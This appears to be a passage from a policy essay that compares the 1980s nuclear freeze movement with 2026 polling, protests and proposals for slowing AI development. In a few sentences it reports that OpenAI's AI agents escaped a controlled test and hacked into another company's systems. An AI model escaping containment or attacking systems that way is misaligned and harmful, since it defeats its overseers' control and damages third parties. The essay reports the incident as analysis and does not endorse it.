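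Reagan's diary supports the claim that he sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In February 1986, when some of his advisers wanted to call Gorbachev's plan a publicity stunt, he told them to accept its goals and work out the details. But he had held these beliefs throughout his first term without reaching a nuclear arms agreement, and at Reykjavik he put SDI ahead of abolition.

His remark about being "hard put to explain" a refusal also suggests he was thinking about how a refusal would look. That week Shultz reminded sceptical officials that the president wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and called it "a political hot button". Neither man mentioned the freeze. Still, public opinion was evidently one reason Washington could not ignore the plan, even four years after the march in New York.

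### The gap between the marches and the treaties

The American campaign was largest in June 1982, five and a half years before Reagan signed the INF Treaty. If the protests caused the treaty, their influence must have outlasted them.

In the autumn of 1986, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1986 Chicago Council Survey* found that 67 per cent of Americans favoured an immediate mutual freeze, while only 14 per cent wanted to build more weapons first. Eighty per cent wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate arms control agreements, but only 10 per cent named nuclear war or a related issue among the country's biggest problems. Reagan could therefore expect the public to welcome a treaty, but he did not face much public pressure to sign one.

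The sociologist David Meyer thinks that movements often fade because they have had some success. In *How to Save the World*, he argues that people stop marching when their government seems to be dealing with the problem, and that the Reagan administration's return to arms control had this effect. He also claims that this return gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms. The first claim fits the American record fairly well, because Reagan did open talks and soften his language. The second is more doubtful, because those talks had collapsed by the end of 1983, more than a year before Gorbachev took office.

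Meyer adds that leaders rarely admit to giving in to protesters, so their memoirs are poor evidence on the question. He proposes looking instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without protest. This is reasonable, but the treaties have several other explanations. American protest, the military build-up, Soviet economic trouble and Reagan's convictions were all present by 1983, when relations were at their worst. The difference in 1985 was a new Soviet leader. The other causes may still have been necessary, but none had been enough.

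Von Hippel believes the freeze movement influenced Gorbachev. In his account, Soviet leaders thought arms manufacturers and the military ran the United States, until the freeze campaign showed them an opposing force that might make negotiation possible. His opinion is worth considering because he knew Gorbachev's advisers, but he had never heard of Gorbachev before 1985 and offers no document or conversation as evidence. Savranskaya and Blanton describe a similar change in Gorbachev's view of America, but date it to his meeting with Reagan in Geneva.

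The best-documented effect of American politics on Gorbachev is awkward for the peace movement because it came partly from the strength of the Republican right. In his memo, Yakovlev persuaded Gorbachev to negotiate on the INF missiles separately, partly by pointing to that strength and to the approaching presidential election. He argued that Gorbachev needed to sign something soon if he wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was still in office.

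### What did people in the Soviet Union want?

Nobody knows how many Soviet citizens wanted a freeze, because there is no good Soviet counterpart to the Gallup and CBS polls. Even if pollsters had asked, the answers would have been hard to trust. The government officially supported a freeze and had exiled Sakharov for condemning its invasion of Afghanistan, so most people would have had little reason to tell a stranger they opposed a freeze.

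Public opinion also had no obvious way to affect Soviet weapons decisions. A senior official quoted by Savranskaya and Blanton said that the defence minister and three party secretaries decided on their own to deploy the SS-20, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

Soviet leaders used the idea of a freeze when it suited them. They showed little enthusiasm for the American campaign in 1981 but backed a freeze at the United Nations a year later. Under Gorbachev's plan of January 1986, Britain, France and China would freeze their nuclear arsenals while the superpowers cut theirs. He came closest to carrying out part of the American campaign's proposal when he halted nuclear testing.

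The polls therefore measured Americans' support for a mutual freeze, but they could not show whether the Soviet public wanted one too. The treaties did not depend on Soviet public support, since Gorbachev could make his concessions without it. Majority support in the United States mattered in a more limited way, by making it likely that Americans would welcome an agreement.

### An attempt to put numbers on it

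In a study of whether protests could slow AI, one researcher estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points.

These figures are meant to show how many percentage points protests added to the chance of an event. If a treaty had a 60 per cent chance without protests and a 70 per cent chance with them, protests added ten points. The study originally subtracted the chance without protests from 100, which would give 40 points in this case, as if protests had made the treaty certain. The researcher corrected the definition after a reader pointed out the mistake.

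The numbers are the researcher's personal judgements, made after a few hours' reading on each of several historical cases. The researcher disclosed this and having taken part in AI protests. Some of the history is also wrong. The study says Reagan went from claiming that the Soviets had manipulated protesters to telling the protesters "I'm with you", but he said "I'm with you" in April 1982 and made his best-known accusation of Soviet manipulation seven months later. It is also unclear what the study means by his "move towards" a freeze, since he never accepted one.

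The study has better evidence from 1983, when Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might visit Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that Reagan was thinking about public opinion, but he never made the trip.

The two estimates can be checked against each other. If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's approach, its effect on the treaties should equal its effect on Reagan multiplied by how much his change raised the chance of a treaty. Dividing 5 by 20 and 15 by 40 puts that increase at about 25 to 38 percentage points. That is plausible, but the calculation leaves out the European protests that helped produce the zero option and any direct influence of protest on Gorbachev.

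Protest probably affected Reagan's behaviour more than it affected the treaties, as the researcher thought. The historical evidence supports that ranking, but it is far too rough to tell an effect of 5 points on the treaties from one of zero or 25.

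## How does opinion on restraining AI compare with opinion on the freeze?

Among Americans who had an opinion, roughly four in five favoured slowing down AI in September 2026, about the same share as had favoured a nuclear freeze in 1983. But nearly a third of Americans took no side on AI, so supporters of a slowdown made up only 55 per cent of all adults, compared with about 72 per cent for the freeze. In its 1983 question, Gallup told people that the Soviet Union would freeze too, while pollsters asking about AI have mostly left China out or mentioned it only as a competitor. Even fewer people named AI as the country's main problem than had named the danger of war in 1982.

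### What the pollsters asked

In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent favoured slowing AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 13 per cent thought slowing it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Among those with an opinion, then, 81 per cent were in favour (55 ÷ (55 + 13)). The same calculation for the May 1983 Gallup poll, in which about 72 per cent supported a freeze and 16 per cent opposed it, gives 82 per cent.

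Almost all of the 17-point gap therefore comes from people who took no side. Some of it may come from the polling method, since clicking "not sure" on a screen is easier than saying it to an interviewer. Americans had also lived with nuclear weapons for nearly four decades by 1983, whereas most heard little about AI until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

Other wordings produce bigger majorities. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 per cent preferred speed despite possible mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Those shares add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for undecided people, and few people would choose an option that mentions mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported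 that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, though people can think this without wanting anyone to slow it down.

Forsberg proposed a halt, so the closest comparison is a question about pausing AI development. The polling company Public First asked one for Politico on 13–15 September, interviewing over 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, reports that 45 to 51 per cent supported a pause, depending on the country. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted work on more powerful systems to continue.

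Very few people in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults, taken on 16–18 September, wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). This need not contradict the Public First result. Public First described only two positions, pausing and carrying on, so people who wanted something in between had to pick one. "Stop completely" also sounds permanent, unlike a pause. The Chicago Council had a similar result in 1982, when it gave people three options on the freeze and only just over half chose the bilateral one.

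### The nearest matches

The table puts the main freeze results beside the closest AI results from 2025 and 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* continues the series that measured concern about war in the 1980s. News organisations commissioned all the other AI polls in the table.

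| Measure | Nuclear freeze | AI | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for a halt or slowdown | About 72% for a US–Soviet freeze (Gallup, May 1983) | 55% call a slowdown a good thing (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026); 45–51% in six countries want a pause (Public First, September 2026) | Loosely: the AI results do not specify that a rival joins |
| Support for an agreement with the rival | The same 72% | No comparable result found | – |
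| Support if the rival stays out | 22% for a freeze by the United States alone (Gallup, May 1983) | No comparable result found | – |
| Support if nobody can check the rival | No direct question; 47% agreed in 1980 that the United States should not sign because the Russians would probably cheat (Harris) | No comparable result found | – |
| Belief that catastrophe is likely | About 40% thought nuclear war likely or inevitable (average of polls, 1982) | 27% think AI is likely to make humanity extinct (The Argument, May–June 2026) | Loosely: extinction is a more extreme outcome than war |
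| Most important problem | 3% named war (Gallup, October 1982) | 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, September 2026) | Fairly well: the same question, but the category is wider than AI |
| Awareness | At most 57% had heard of the campaign (Newsweek, March 1982) | 69% had followed news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) | Loosely: one is a public campaign, the other a news story |

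The three rows without an AI result matter most for an agreement between the United States and China. An older poll comes closest to filling them. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,040 people. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

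This question was about American power and did not involve Chinese consent, so the result is weak evidence about how people would view an agreement. The institute also had a stake in the result. Its director, Daniel Colson, said that people thought stopping AI was not an option and giving the industry free rein was risky, and that they overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" when the institute presented one. He was probably right, but people usually like a moderate option when a pollster presents it between two unattractive ones.

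The recent questions do not specify what China would do, so it is unclear which freeze figure to compare with the 55 per cent. People who imagined the whole world slowing down were answering something like the bilateral freeze question, while people who imagined only American companies slowing down were answering something more like the unilateral one. If most respondents imagined only American companies slowing down, restraint on AI is far more popular than the unilateral freeze was, but if most imagined a worldwide slowdown, it is somewhat less popular than the bilateral freeze was.

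### Would supporters let China get ahead?

Reuters and Ipsos also asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. These answers allow a rough division of the 55 per cent, like the one for the freeze.

If firm supporters are defined as people who both welcomed a slowdown and put safety first, they made up between 28 per cent (55 + 73 − 100) and 55 per cent of the public. Conditional supporters, who welcomed a slowdown but did not put safety first, made up at most 27 per cent. On this definition, at least half of those who wanted a slowdown were firm, compared with 42 per cent of those who wanted a freeze.

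The AI poll was a much easier test of support for restraint, though. Firm supporters of the freeze had accepted a Soviet advantage. Reuters and Ipsos only asked people to rank two good things, so people could choose safety without accepting a Chinese lead. They could easily believe that careful American companies would stay ahead anyway.

CBS's poll, taken the same week, suggests that many people did want both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China. Most respondents thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China, yet slowing down was also the most popular course. People who hold both views would be happiest if China slowed down too. A slowdown by the United States alone would satisfy them only as long as the American lead lasted. Conditional supporters of the freeze thought about Soviet missiles in roughly the same way.

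It is hard to say how many people both think AI is moving too fast and consider competing with China highly important. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said such competition was a highly important aim for the government's AI policy. If the figure was 45 per cent, and 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, then at least 9 per cent held both views (64 + 45 − 100), and as many as 45 per cent could have. About eight in ten said it was highly important to keep AI under human control, so competition was clearly the lower priority, but people rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them.

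Public First came closer to asking about the trade-off. According to Irtafax, nearly half of the Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not yield to other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. The same voters favoured a pause by only 44 to 40 per cent. Some may have given both answers, but the two groups add up to less than 100 per cent, so they need not have overlapped.

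People in several of the six countries were more willing to fall behind. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, a Romanian article on the same poll, reported that a sizeable share would accept their country lagging in AI if that made the technology safer. But the European Union has few companies building the most advanced models. Germany and Spain have no lead to lose, so Germans and Spaniards who agree to fall behind are giving up less than Americans who do.

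A question stating that China would take the lead would probably shrink the firm group, just as mentioning a Soviet advantage reduced support for the freeze in 1982. The 28 per cent minimum happens to be close to the 30 per cent who accepted that advantage, but it comes from a much milder question, so it can't be treated as the same kind of minimum.

None of these polls covered China, so they also don't show whether the Chinese public would welcome a slowdown. Nobody had reliable figures for Soviet opinion on the freeze, either.

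### Did the events of 2026 change people's minds?

Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could be on course to wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. If events can move public opinion, these seem likely to have done so. Testing whether they did requires polls in which the same pollster asked the same question before and after.

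Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share saying yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest so far. A rise that small could be due to chance. The August poll also came after the hacking had become public, so comparing the two polls mainly tests the effect of what happened in September.

Gallup has the best series on salience. Technology accounted for 1 per cent of answers in August and September, up from less than half a per cent from May to July. The rise may not be a response to the hacking, because technology had also reached 1 per cent in April, before the hacking, and 1 per cent of a sample of a thousand is about ten people. Gallup dates its September survey from the first of the month, so it can have picked up little of the reaction to the developers' calls.

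Comparing figures from two different pollsters would be misleading. In May, 71 per cent of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast (YouGov 2026), and in late September AP-NORC's figure was 64 per cent. The share who thought AI was moving too slowly was 2 per cent in the first poll and 8 per cent in the second, while the share answering "about right" was 27 per cent in both. It would be odd if a summer of AI accidents had made people calmer, and odder still if it had persuaded more of them that AI was moving too slowly. The pollsters' methods are more likely to explain the differences than a change in opinion.

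Some evidence suggests that worry is growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presented results from 18–21 September. Its title conflicts a little with the small change in the Reuters/Ipsos series, but both could be right, because people can come to see the risks as more serious without changing their overall view of AI's effect on society. Still, no available before-and-after figures show a large shift in support for a slowdown itself.

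The clearest long-term change is that concern about AI ending humanity has grown almost entirely among liberals. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The polls are too far apart to attribute the change to that summer's events. The freeze became tied to one party only late in its campaign, but AI may be dividing people by party before any comparable campaign has got going. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

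### Fear and salience

The share of people who fear an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the question, as it did with nuclear war. Across the six countries Public First polled, an average of 12 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while between 55 and 65 per cent, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 33 per cent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent).

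These beliefs have had little effect on which issues people consider important. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and prioritised AI. More than nine in ten of the people expecting extinction therefore thought at least two other issues mattered more. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who did prioritise AI were not expecting extinction, and presumably had other worries, such as jobs.

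Gallup's 1 per cent is lower than this 6 per cent partly because its question is open-ended. Gallup may also have counted some answers about AI under other categories. In September, 1 per cent of answers were classed as unemployment and 5 per cent as miscellaneous non-economic problems. Even if all of these had been about AI, the total would have been 7 per cent.

Economic worries also competed less with AI for public attention in September 2026 than they had with war during the recession of 1982. Inflation was the most common economic complaint, at 13 per cent, second overall to complaints about the government and its leaders, at 30 per cent. Concern about war grew once the economy recovered, but AI's low ranking is harder to attribute to the economy, so there is less reason to expect concern about AI to grow in the same way.

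Similarly, street protests over AI have been much smaller than those for the freeze. On 21 March 2026, about 200 people joined "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco, then the largest AI safety protest in American history, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Earlier ones had drawn about 25. Forsberg first proposed the freeze to about 600 people in December 1979, and at least 750,000 marched in New York two and a half years later.

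The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, said he wanted a request that company leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest possible crowd. He settled on asking each company to pause if the others did too. Like Forsberg, he made the proposal mutual and left most of the details for later, which helped people with different worries march together. But his proposal was aimed at companies, so polls about what the government should do don't measure support for it.

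Plans for new data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI, have drawn bigger crowds. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting about one in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than 100 spoke against it, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Most of the opposition was about the data centre's effects on Howell.

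### AI in the November 2026 elections

Data centres were also how most voters encountered AI as an issue in the midterm elections on 3 November. More than half of voters called them a major factor in their choice, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one built in their community.

Asking whether an issue is "a major factor" tends to overstate how much it matters to voters, because they can say yes to as many issues as they like. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and nearly as many said so of the cost of living. CBS News (2026) reported that when voters had to pick the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The pattern was the same in 1982 and 1984, when many people wanted a freeze but voted on the economy.

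Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway, much as over half of Reagan's voters in 1984 probably favoured a freeze. Overall, most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and both won, but it is hard to say how much the issue helped them. Roughly six in ten voters said Trump was a factor in their House vote, and his approval rating in the early exit polls was 38 per cent, so Democrats had much else in their favour.

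Voters also did not see AI policy as belonging to either party. Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party would handle it better. The Republicans were in a stronger position on nuclear arms by the 1984 election.

Opposition to a data centre is also a poor substitute for a vote on slowing AI. Earlier CBS polling found that people objected mainly to the effects on the environment and local resources. A company that loses in one county can build in another. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to object, but someone who thinks AI is developing at the right speed may still not want a data centre nearby.

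The freeze referendums of 1982 showed that majority support for the freeze could survive a public campaign, though often by smaller margins than in the polls. Majority support for restraining AI has not yet been tested in that way, and CBS's reports on the exit polls mention no ballot measure on slowing AI.

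## Is a freeze on AI enough like a nuclear freeze for the lesson to carry over?

The lesson carries over only partly. The nuclear freeze is a good guide to how a campaign can win a majority for mutual restraint, and how a president can borrow its language while giving up little. We can learn much less from it about what an AI agreement would contain, because computation is harder to count than missiles, private companies are building the technology, and the danger that worries many campaigners most does not depend on a rival's intentions. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but they had not agreed to slow AI down.

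### The case for the comparison

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the fullest case for the comparison in The Nation in September 2026. He thinks Forsberg's demand worked because anyone could understand it and because it bound both superpowers, so it could attract retired admirals, trade unions, pacifists and people who wanted to balance the budget. Their pressure pushed Reagan towards arms control, and his shift gave Gorbachev room at home to make concessions. Lovely thinks AI has its own version of what Kehler called the "nuclear priesthood", experts who prefer technical proposals and private influence to public campaigning. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, an appeal for his book, he wrote that researching the freeze had helped convince him that AI could be stopped.

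The first half of this argument fits the evidence well. The second half is weaker, because Gorbachev's own thinking explains his concessions better than Reagan's change of tone. A campaign for an AI freeze could have as much success with the American public as the nuclear freeze campaign did and still need a Chinese leader willing to make concessions, as Gorbachev was.

Some campaigners make a stronger claim than Lovely's. The American advocacy group Irreplaceable says on its web page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But the new American missiles still went to Europe in 1983, and the arms talks collapsed.

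PauseAI, an international campaign for a treaty to pause advanced AI, has a more careful account of what public pressure can do. Its case appears in da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

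- a public mandate that politicians can see;
- agreement among influential people that pausing is the responsible course;
- political will in several major powers;
- a technical plan that is ready to use;
- an organisation able to exploit a sudden event.

The freeze had the first of these in 1982. It lacked the second, because the House was evenly split and the administration was hostile, and it lacked the fourth, because nobody had written an authoritative text. On this account, the campaign's failure to get a freeze is unsurprising, and a large majority for slowing AI would be only one of several things an agreement needs.

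### The case against

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attacks two proposals, one of which is an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five countries had recognised arsenals when the NPT was ratified, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The article argues that American protection did more than the treaty to keep most allies from building their own. It also says a treaty would come too late to stop dangerous hacking tools, because developers have already released "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese hackers have used one against Taiwanese government websites.

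The NPT is a poor stand-in for the freeze, because it bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, while a freeze would stop countries that have them from adding more. Four new nuclear-armed countries in over half a century is also a bad record only by a strict standard. The point about open-weight models is better, because no freeze could recall a model that people have already copied. But Forsberg's freeze would also have left existing nuclear weapons in place, and its purpose was to prevent new ones.

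The article also criticizes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. The article calls this unilateral disarmament, which is mostly fair, although the export ban would also slow some other countries. Few Americans supported a unilateral nuclear freeze.

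In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Rothman (2026) takes a different view. He repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". On this view, the two proposals could be very similar, and that would make an AI freeze a bad idea.

Some people who fear AI doubt that protest will help. One objected to the study that tried to measure the influence of past protests, pointing out that none of those movements had faced companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The researcher replied by citing Germany, where a 2010 law extending the lives of nuclear power stations was worth about €73 billion to energy companies. The government reversed course the next year, after the Fukushima accident and large demonstrations. This is a useful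 counterexample, though Germany could replace the electricity it was giving up, and the researcher accepted that AI matters more strategically.

The same critic worried that loud campaigners would make claims that officials knew were wrong. The critic preferred the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because clear scientific agreement supported the campaign against them. Another reader pointed out that people had used most of these technologies for years before restricting them. Waiting for that kind of experience with very advanced AI might mean restricting it too late.

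### What would stop, and who would count it?

A freeze on AI has no agreed text. The nearest equivalents to the main parts of Forsberg's proposal look something like this:

| Nuclear freeze | Nearest AI equivalent | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop producing plutonium and uranium for weapons | Stop making or installing more advanced AI chips | Chip factories and large data centres |
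| Stop test explosions | Stop training more powerful models | Heavy use of electricity, which other computing also causes |
| Stop deploying new missiles | Stop releasing new models | Public releases, but not models that a company uses only in-house |
| Keep existing weapons | Keep using existing models | Very little once people have downloaded copies |

Developers improve a model by training it, which means running vast amounts of data through it on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The size of a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. If the chips are identical and equally busy, 10,000 of them running for 100 days do as much computation as 100,000 running for ten. Counting a country's chips therefore lets an inspector work out how much training it could do, but not how much it has done.

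A limit on the size of a training run would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a developer could get the same result from a run one-eighth the size. The treaty would have to halve its limit each year to stay equally strict. Critics of the nuclear freeze made a similar complaint about missile guidance software.

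Forsberg's argument that a complete halt is easier to check than a partial one also applies to AI. But a complete halt on AI would sacrifice more than a nuclear freeze, because the chips that train powerful models can also do useful work that nobody wants to ban.

The United States already tries to keep track of chips, though not to enforce a freeze. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to more advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Washington evidently could not control China's access by restricting shipments alone, and an arms control inspector who counted only the chips inside China would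 likewise miss the computing power it rents abroad. The restrictions are meant to keep China behind, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust an American proposal to count chips.

### Company products and the American lead

Cancelling the MX missile would have cost contractors money and eliminated some jobs, but it would not have taken a product away from the public. A freeze on AI would affect services people use every day, or at least the improvements they expect. It would also affect investors. By November 2026 Anthropic had sold shares to the public in an eagerly awaited offering, according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

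Private ownership also has an advantage for campaigners. The government can restrict American companies by law without asking Beijing, and protesters can put pressure on the people who run and staff them. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and another protester began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, asking Google to stop releasing new models if everyone else agreed to stop. They ended the strike after two and a half weeks for health reasons. Four months later a journalist asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he answered "I think so", according to Understanding AI. His support was conditional, like most Americans' support for the freeze, and it does not require him to do anything until his competitors agree.

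Reagan's best argument against a nuclear freeze was that it would lock in a Soviet lead, whereas a freeze on AI in 2026 would probably lock in an American one. The size of that lead is disputed. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in developing its own chips. Three months earlier David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had attacked a proposal to make companies submit new models for testing. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Sacks thought approval might take years, as it can for drugs and aircraft. Both could be right, since Bessent was talking about chips and Sacks about models. But a large lead in chips would make a short delay in releasing models less dangerous.

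An American lead in AI should make a freeze easier to sell to Americans, since the people who conditionally supported a nuclear freeze in 1982 mainly wanted to avoid falling behind. The same lead should make a freeze harder to sell to China. Yet Xi Jinping has asked for coordination, while Donald Trump has opposed global rules. Trump may expect the American lead to grow if nobody stops. Xi has not offered to halt AI development, so he has committed himself to little, as the Soviet Union did when it voted for a nuclear freeze at the United Nations in 1982.

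### A danger without a Hiroshima

Lovely accepts that the freeze campaign had an obvious advantage, because the danger was undeniable. An atomic bomb had already destroyed Hiroshima. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* reports that within days of the attack, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for an international body to control the bomb.

Nothing comparable has happened with AI. The closest event so far was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, as Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* recounts. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week in September when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Coxon's prediction seems to have recruited more people than the real accident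 did, though many of them had probably heard about the accident first.

Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, but people still argued throughout the 1980s about how likely a nuclear war was and whether the MX missile made one more likely. With AI, people disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe and also about whether the feared kind is possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Sacks calls loss of control a legitimate worry but says there is "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. Some opponents of the AI industry dismiss talk of extinction as hype that helps the companies, which makes it harder to build one campaign around that danger.

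### When the rival is not the danger

In 1982 Americans feared a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles were a large part of the danger, so a mutual freeze offered Americans an end to new Soviet weapons in return for giving up new ones of their own. Misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could come from an American laboratory as easily as a Chinese one. Wherever it came from, it would threaten people in both countries, even if neither government wanted to harm the other.

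This changes what each side gains by stopping. Suppose that American and Chinese development each carry an independent 5 per cent chance of a global disaster. The combined chance is 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If only the United States stopped, the chance would fall by nearly half, to 5 per cent. If both stopped, it would fall to zero. But if China responded to an American stop by hurrying and taking fewer precautions, its own risk might rise to 10 per cent, leaving Americans slightly worse off than if neither country had stopped.

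There is a good argument that mutual restraint would be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that secretly built extra missiles mainly endangered its enemy, while a country that secretly trained a misaligned AI would also endanger itself. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to keep the bargain, even if it doesn't trust the other. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that the United States, China and other countries should jointly stop superintelligent AI.

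The argument applies only to governments that believe in the danger. Let *p* be the chance that cheating ends in disaster, *G* the gain from winning the race and *L* the loss from a disaster. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If the loss is nine times the gain, cheating is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 10 per cent. A government that put the risk at 20 per cent would keep the agreement without inspectors, and one that put it at 1 per cent would be tempted to cheat. So the less two governments agree about the risk, the more they need verification, and verification is the weakest part of an AI freeze.

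Winning public support may be harder too. In the 1980s, fear of the Soviet Union made people distrust an agreement but also gave them a reason to want one. Fear of China mostly gives people a reason to develop AI faster, so it competes with fear of AI. In 1945 an editorial in The Nation observed that "the immediate fears of a possible foe" had more political force than the distant fear of atomic destruction. That seems at least as true when the distant fear is of an accident.

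Some Americans have dealt with the conflict by seeking restraint at home and rivalry abroad. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI, published an "America First" platform in October that also called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Its supporters might tell a pollster they favored slowing AI, but that would not mean they wanted a deal with China.

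On balance, the shared danger should make an agreement easier to keep once both governments accept that the danger is real, though it probably makes the agreement harder to campaign for.

### How companies and campaigners responded in 2026

No missile manufacturer asked for a nuclear freeze, but in the summer of 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, counted more than 1,100 signatories, and the Free Beacon later referred to thousands. Lovely welcomed the letter but thought it did not go far enough. The letter asked for tools for slowing development, which a government could provide without using them.

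On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This was a concrete step, but slowing the industry still depended on everyone else. By late November Anthropic was a listed company and had told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity.

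People who warn about a technology while being paid to build it can still be right. *Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), a review of a history of nuclear science with the same title, recounts how physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became models for later independent critics of nuclear weapons. Yet both had contracts with weapons makers, and they had submitted a draft supporting the weapon that their published article opposed. Their example is a reason to judge AI companies by what they stop doing as well as by what they write.

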